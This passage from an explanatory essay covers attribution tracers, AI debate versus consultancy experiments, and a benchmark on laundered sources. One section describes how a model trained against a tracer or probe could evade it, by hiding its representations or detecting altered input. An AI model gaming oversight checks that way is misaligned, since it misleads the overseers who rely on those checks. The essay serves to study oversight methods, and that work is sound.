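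Tracing is much harder for an agent that reads hundreds of pages. If an agent has 200,000 tokens of retrieved text in view when it writes its report, 32 ContextCite trials, each deleting about half of the text, would require the model to process about 3.2 million tokens. The same trials can serve every statement in the report, but a report that draws on many sources would probably need more of them. MIRAGE needs two ordinary passes through the model, plus a more compute-intensive gradient calculation for each dependent word.

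Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* that the computation ContextCite requires makes it hard to use in practice. They instead trained small models to find the sentences that support an answer, and people who saw those sentences checked answers faster and more accurately. This is good evidence that checkable quotations are useful in practice. But the small models don't examine how the first model produced its answer, so they can't replace a tracer.

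Even with a larger computing budget, deleting a page from the final input could miss much of its influence. A page the agent read early may have affected what it searched for later. Deleting that page leaves the later searches and their results in place, so its score could be close to zero even though it shaped the whole report. To measure its full influence, one would have to remove it at the start and run the agent again, and the new report might not contain the same statements.

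### Training against a tracer

If a tracer worked well, a developer might want to reward models whose quotations match its scores. But the model might learn to get matching scores without quoting the sources it used. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains a similar problem with using a probe to penalise a model for representing a concept in a particular way. If the model earns more reward by using the concept, training can shift it to another representation that the probe doesn't detect. Likewise, a model penalised for showing signs of a remembered answer could still answer from memory in a way the tracer doesn't detect.

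Rewards based on deletion are less open to this, because they measure an effect on the answer instead of an internal sign of it. A model could satisfy such a reward as intended, by making its answers depend on the passages it cites, but it could also learn to recognise altered input. Qwen2.5-14B already flagged some of the false facts in Abbas and colleagues' test. A model that became less certain whenever text seemed to be missing would make its sources look more influential than they were. SelfCite's training changes only the citations, so it doesn't test what would happen if the answers could change too.

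A safer policy is to keep the tracer out of training and use it only to check the finished model. Some pressure would remain if developers kept retraining until a model passed, but much less than if they used the tracer to reward every response. They would also need to validate the check on models trained for approval, since the sleeper-agent probe failed on the model that Wen and colleagues trained.

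### How much to rely on a tracer now

Interpretability research has become more practical and less ambitious. DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Anthropic's team has made a similar change, and Lindsey writes that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

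An unreliable tracer can still be worth using if its mistakes are cheap. Suppose it flags citations whose answers may have come from memory, and missing one of these costs c times as much as a false alarm. Abbas and colleagues show that flagging pays only if

share of flags that are right > 1 / (1 + c)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are correct. Their detector never got above 45%, because most answers did come from the passages. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, flagging helps when more than one flag in six is correct. With that weighting, in the best case they found, on Qwen2.5-14B, flagging 35% of the claims reduced the weighted total of mistakes by 46%. That might suit a medical reference whose staff can recheck a third of its citations, but it would be a poor basis for telling ordinary readers which citations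 to trust.

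## Setting an opponent to attack the evidence

The other proposed remedy has a second model look for what the quotation left out, and doesn't involve the first model's internals. Menick and colleagues suggested this as a way to catch cherry-picking. An agent that selects evidence against a claim could refute a misleading quotation with further quotations. In their example of the study that failed to replicate, the opponent could quote the failed replications. In the interview with Filan, Irving agreed that a model trained to find another model's mistakes could also check whether the other model's evidence was misleading.

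Adding an opponent doesn't make the first model's quotation more faithful. The opponent also starts with a position and looks for the most persuasive passages to support it, so both models are rationalising. The reader may still benefit, because each side gains by bringing up what the other omitted.

### The debate game

Irving's plan for GopherCite goes back to his earlier work at OpenAI. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described a game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge awards the win to the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, an agent trained to win should learn to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether it holds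 in a particular setting.

In their example, two agents debate where a traveller should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each agent raises the objection most likely to win, so the judge hears one short line of argument instead of everything the two could have said.

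Irving and colleagues borrowed notation from complexity theory to describe what the second agent adds. Let q be the question and H the judge's verdict, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. A single agent can win the judge's acceptance if

∃x. H(q, x) = 1

which means that there is some statement x that the judge accepts. With an opponent, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) = 1

so there must be a statement x that the judge accepts whatever reply y the opponent makes. For a system like GopherCite, x is the answer with its quotation. A cherry-picked quotation can meet the first condition and fail the second, because the omitted passage is one of the possible replies.

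The game can also settle some claims that no short quotation could support. The 2018 paper gives a procedure for counting prime numbers that would also work for counting the Wikipedia articles on plants that contain the word "foam", an example where Menick and colleagues doubted that an opponent would help. Suppose there are 65,536 articles and the model states how many contain the word. It must also state the count for each half of the list. If the total is wrong, either the two counts don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong. The opponent names a wrong count, and the model must split that half in the same way. After 16 halvings, the two models disagree about a single article, so the judge only has to check the addition and read that article. The opponent, however, has to know the true counts.

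Most sources are too long for a judge to read, so the 2018 design lets agents reveal small parts of them, provided the revealed parts cannot be false. In a first test, two agents competed to reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. With six pixels, this raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. GopherCite's constrained sampling gives a similar guarantee for text.

### An opponent in the 16-passage example

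The earlier example of selected passages shows how much an opponent can add. Each passage has a 0.5 probability of seeming to support a true answer and a 0.1 probability of seeming to support a false one, and a reader shown the best of 16 is 55% confident in the answer. Suppose the question has only two possible answers, one true and one false, and an opponent now searches 16 passages for support for the rival answer.

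If the first answer is true, the opponent is trying to support a false one, and the probability that it finds no support is 0.9¹⁶, or about 18.5%. If the first answer is false, the opponent is trying to support the truth, and the probability that it finds no support is 0.5¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536. A failed search therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first answer by about 12,000, so the reader can be almost certain that it is true.

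Usually, though, the opponent does find a quotation, 81.5% of the time when the first answer is true. Each side then has one supporting quotation. This outcome is equally likely whichever answer is true, so the reader should go back to giving each answer a 50% chance. To do better, the reader has to compare the quality of the two quotations.

If the judge ignores quality, the opponent does nothing to strengthen the training signal. Let t be the probability that a search finds support for the true answer and f the probability that it finds support for the false one. The true answer wins outright with probability t(1 − f) and the false answer with probability f(1 − t). Ties count equally for both, so the true answer's advantage is

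t(1 − f) − f(1 − t) = t − f

With 16 passages this is 19 points, the same as the gap without an opponent. But the opponent makes the evidence easier to interpret. If the first model's answer is equally likely to be true or false, a single search fails on about 9% of questions, which settles them, while two searches settle about 18.5%. On the rest, the reader knows that the evidence is tied.

Irving's plan also called for several quotations, which help much more in this example. The table shows how often each answer has at least the required number of supporting passages out of 16.

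| Quotations required | True answer succeeds | False answer succeeds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 81% | 19 points |
| 2 | 100% | 49% | 51 points |
| 3 | 99.8% | 21% | 79 points |
| 5 | 96% | 1.7% | **94 points** |
| 8 | 60% | 0.01% | 60 points |

A single model could also supply five quotations, but its reader would need to know whether five is a lot. With two sides, the reader can compare how much support each one finds. If both search 16 passages and show everything they find, the true answer has more supporting passages about 99.4% of the time. The reader doesn't need to know how often false answers find support, or how many passages each side searched, as long as both searched the same number. GopherCite's raters lacked both facts when they judged a lone quotation.

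These figures depend on the passages being independent and both models searching equally well. They also don't account for the opponent attacking the first quotation directly, for instance by showing the sentence that follows it.

### Quotations chosen for an assigned answer

Before GopherCite, *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) gave each possible answer to a reading question its own agent. Each agent picked the sentence from the passage that would make a judge model most confident in its assigned answer. In one passage, a conversation about the future, the agents found three sentences that each made the judge over 99% confident in a different answer.

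People then answered 100 questions from RACE, a set of English exams with four options per question, after reading only one agent's sentence. The best agent's sentence was genuine but chosen to persuade. It raised the share of people who chose the agent's answer from 52.5% to 74.6% when that answer was right, and roughly doubled it, from 15.8% to 31.1%, when the answer was wrong.

When people instead read the sentences that agents had chosen for all four answers, their accuracy was 73.2% with the best agents. It was 52.5% with no text and 82.3% with the whole passage, which was more than five times as long. People did just as well (73.5%) with sentences that other people had picked without favouring any answer, so competition between agents was a workable substitute for a neutral selector but did not improve on one.

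Adding arguments to quoted excerpts did not help people answer questions about longer stories in two studies. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people had 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Some also saw excerpts that writers had chosen to support the right answer and a wrong one, and others saw those excerpts with the writers' arguments. On the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts and 71.7% with the excerpts and arguments. People were also a few percentage points more likely to choose an answer for each extra excerpt attached to it.

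The writers had not replied to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments with further excerpts in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Accuracy was 72.2% with the full exchange and 74.8% with excerpts alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. These readers could search the story themselves for up to five minutes, which left less for an opponent to reveal.

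### Debate against a single advocate

Later experiments hid the story from the judge and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy closely matches Filan's worry, since the advocate has to defend a fixed answer with the most convincing quotations it can find. GopherCite's situation is less harsh because the model can learn to choose a true answer.

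In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people play all the roles, many of them members of a university debating team. Software marked genuine quotations in both debates and consultancies. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

Consultants quoted slightly more text per round than the two debaters together, so the amount of quoted text doesn't explain the difference. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This is cherry-picking, and more quotations from the same advocate did not prevent it. In 46% of the debates that ended in a mistake, the honest debater had not used important evidence from the story.

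With GPT-4 as the advocate, Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between debate and consultancy. Judges scored 78% after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 chose its quotations poorly and argued badly for wrong answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a different result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by making the models more persuasive. For each turn, they generated 16 arguments and had a model without access to the story choose the most convincing. GopherCite's reward model chose among candidate answers in much the same way.

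| Judge | No advocate | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | **76%** |
| Human | 60% | 78% | **88%** |

Khan and colleagues also varied the number of candidate arguments they selected from. As consultants became more persuasive, judges became less accurate, because selection helped consultants more when they were defending wrong answers. In debates, judges became more accurate as the models became more persuasive, because the models improved more at arguing for the right answer. This is the best evidence that an opponent can change the effect of optimising for approval. The result for consultants also agrees with Wen and colleagues' study, where training a single advocate on approval made its wrong answers more convincing.

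Irving had told Filan that the 2018 design was wrong to keep the human silent until the end, because judges need to ask questions. In Khan and colleagues' study, however, judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript.

The result depends on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who had never seen the original could not tell. Both debaters also had the full text, a single story of about 8,000 tokens. If they were debating a question about the published scientific literature, they would first have to find their evidence.

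### Harder tasks and stronger models

Debate helped in these studies partly because the debaters could tell the judge things that only they could see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to tasks without a hidden text, using weaker language models as judges, and found that debate gave little or no advantage there over letting the judge answer alone. In versions where the advocate chose its own answer, as GopherCite does, the judge was more likely to approve a wrong answer from a lone advocate than one that an opponent argued against.

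Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments without changing the models themselves. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is closer to quote-citing training because it trained debaters against copies of themselves. As the title states, this made judges more accurate.

Readers of fictional stories also start with no opinion about the answer, whereas *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people who held differing beliefs about COVID-19 on factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

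Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested newer models on programming and logic problems, with nothing hidden from the judge. One model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a critic could agree or disagree. They compared this procedure with and without the critic, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as the judge. It made no detectable difference for the other two pairs.

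In the three successful pairs, adding the critic cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. Accepting wrong answers is the error that matters most when training a model to quote its sources, because it rewards the model for defending them.

Pairs succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairs, judges checked the answer far less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. Their problems had answers that a program can check, and none of the arguments relied on quotations from sources. The equivalent check for GopherCite would be for the judge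 to open the page after the opponent says that the quotation is misleading.

### Many pages, one source

Several quotations are stronger evidence than one only if they come from separate sources. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models notice when sources are not independent. In one scenario, every retrieved page gives 1204 as the founding date of a fictional place called Veramoor. The pages cite one another, and the date originally comes from an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini answered that the date was widely documented, while Claude Opus traced it to a single guess.

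Every quotation in such an answer could be genuine and state the claim outright, so a check of each citation would pass them all. Five of them together are no stronger evidence than the forum post, though they would look strong under the figures for independent passages.

The benchmark has 100 scenarios in which a claim has a weak origin and 96 matched controls in which at least two independent records support the claim. The places and events are invented, so models can't answer from memory. Jiao and colleagues call it laundering when a model presents the weakly sourced claim as established fact. Seven of twelve models laundered between 29% and 96% of the weak cases. The other five laundered at most 5% and still accepted 79% to 100% of the controls, so they weren't simply rejecting every claim.

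Some of those five were reacting to the wording of the original post. In a second test, Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only which pages cited which. GPT-5.5 treated the claim as established in 4 of 100 cases when the pages shared one origin and in 93 of 100 when they had two independent origins. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had laundered only 2% of the original scenarios, accepted the claim in 68 cases with one origin and 75 with two. GPT-4o accepted it in all 100 cases in both conditions.

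The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini, which had laundered the most, increasingly explicit help on 30 of the weak cases.

| What the model received | Cases it still presented as established |
|---|---|
| The citation graph, showing which pages cite which | 22 of 30 |
| The pages at which the citation trails end | 6 of 30 |
| Its own diagnosis, written in a fixed format | 4 of 30 |
| The verdict on what kind of source the claim had | **0 of 30** |

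The graph contained enough information for the model to work out that the pages shared one origin, but this didn't change its answer, whereas a conclusion it could apply directly did. GPT-4o had a related problem. It recognised 97 of the 100 weak cases when Jiao and colleagues asked it directly, but when it then answered from its own prose summary of the pages, it still presented 76 of the claims as established. That number fell to 3 when the summary came with its own verdict.

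This suggests that an opponent could help by stating outright that the five quotations come from one forum post. The benchmark includes a similar condition, in which one of the pages carries an editor's note that the figure is unverified and comes from a single unsupported source. In that condition, no model laundered the figure in more than 4% of cases.

This readiness to follow a verdict is a risk when the verdict is wrong. Jiao and colleagues had a deliberately weak model label the sources, and it marked 41 of the 100 weak cases as independent. Four answering models then saw a summary and the label, but not the pages, and presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 resulting answers. An opponent could do similar damage by passing off copied pages as separate sources, or by dismissing separate sources as copies. The judge would need to follow at least one of the disputed links,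 the kind of checking Elasky and colleagues found necessary.

The opponent's task is also harder on the open web. Every LaunderBench page shows what it cites, but real pages often copy without a link. An opponent would have to infer the copying from dates and similar wording, and might be wrong.

### Objections and replies

A persuasive opponent could talk the judge out of a right answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people had little confidence in their initial answers, and suggests that the advantage of arguing for the truth may shrink as models become more persuasive. Those people faced one model with no opponent, so the finding is mainly a warning about consultancy. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the advantage of arguing for the truth grew as the models became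 more persuasive, but nobody has shown that this continues indefinitely. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have beaten an honest opponent, and that finding them may require more skilled AI debaters.

Another objection is that the opponent may have nothing to quote. In the 16-passage example, a failed search is strong evidence because a true answer almost always has a supporting passage. If one true answer in ten has none, the opponent will fail at least 10% of the time when the first answer is false. The failure then multiplies the odds in favour of the first answer by only 1.85 (18.5% divided by 10%), instead of 12,000.

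An opponent that can both argue and quote depends less on the corpus. In the Red Bull example, it could have pointed out that GopherCite was quoting a slogan, without needing a page that denied the claim. Menick and colleagues similarly suggested that a richer system could allow arguments based on common sense.

An opponent helps less when the available sources favour the wrong answer. Dunn, in *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, tried to fool increasingly strict procedures for checking claims. The strictest required several reputable sources plus another that the checker had found independently. It still accepted the claim that scientists had conclusively shown that precognition, the supposed paranormal ability to foresee events, exists. Dunn found apparent support in an encyclopedia, a news article and books by academics. Believers use the word "precognition"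 more than sceptics do, which probably skews the search results. An opponent might do better by searching for failed replications instead, but the judge would still have to decide between sources that all look respectable.

Judges may be poor at that comparison. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models two real paragraphs that supported opposite answers to a controversial question and recorded which answer they chose. According to Jiao and colleagues' summary, the models gave more weight to surface signs of relevance than to credibility. If an opponent's quotation wins because it repeats more words from the question, training will reward repetition instead of accuracy.

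The best reply is to let the judge abstain. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of those. Abstaining works only if judges know when they are unsure. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were somewhat underconfident after debates at most confidence levels, but overconfident when they claimed to be at least 90% sure.

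Debate also takes more work than showing a rater one quotation. Khan and colleagues' transcripts were up to 900 words long, and their human study took more than a thousand hours of judging. Some of this work may be unnecessary, since removing the later rounds made no measurable difference to Elasky and colleagues' judges, so a single critique gave most of the benefit. The forum post *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”* proposes having a second model look for corroborating or disproving quotations only when the stakes are higher.

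Irving and colleagues expected a reward model to take over most of the judging, and pointed out that after training the debate could stop at the opening answers. A deployed system would then need about as much computation as GopherCite, but its user would see one answer with no reply. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a person in that position as the judge in a consultancy. The user would have to rely on training having made the answers accurate and the quotations fair. Running a critique alongside the answer, at least for disputed or high-stakes claims, would give the user some of the protection that the judges had.
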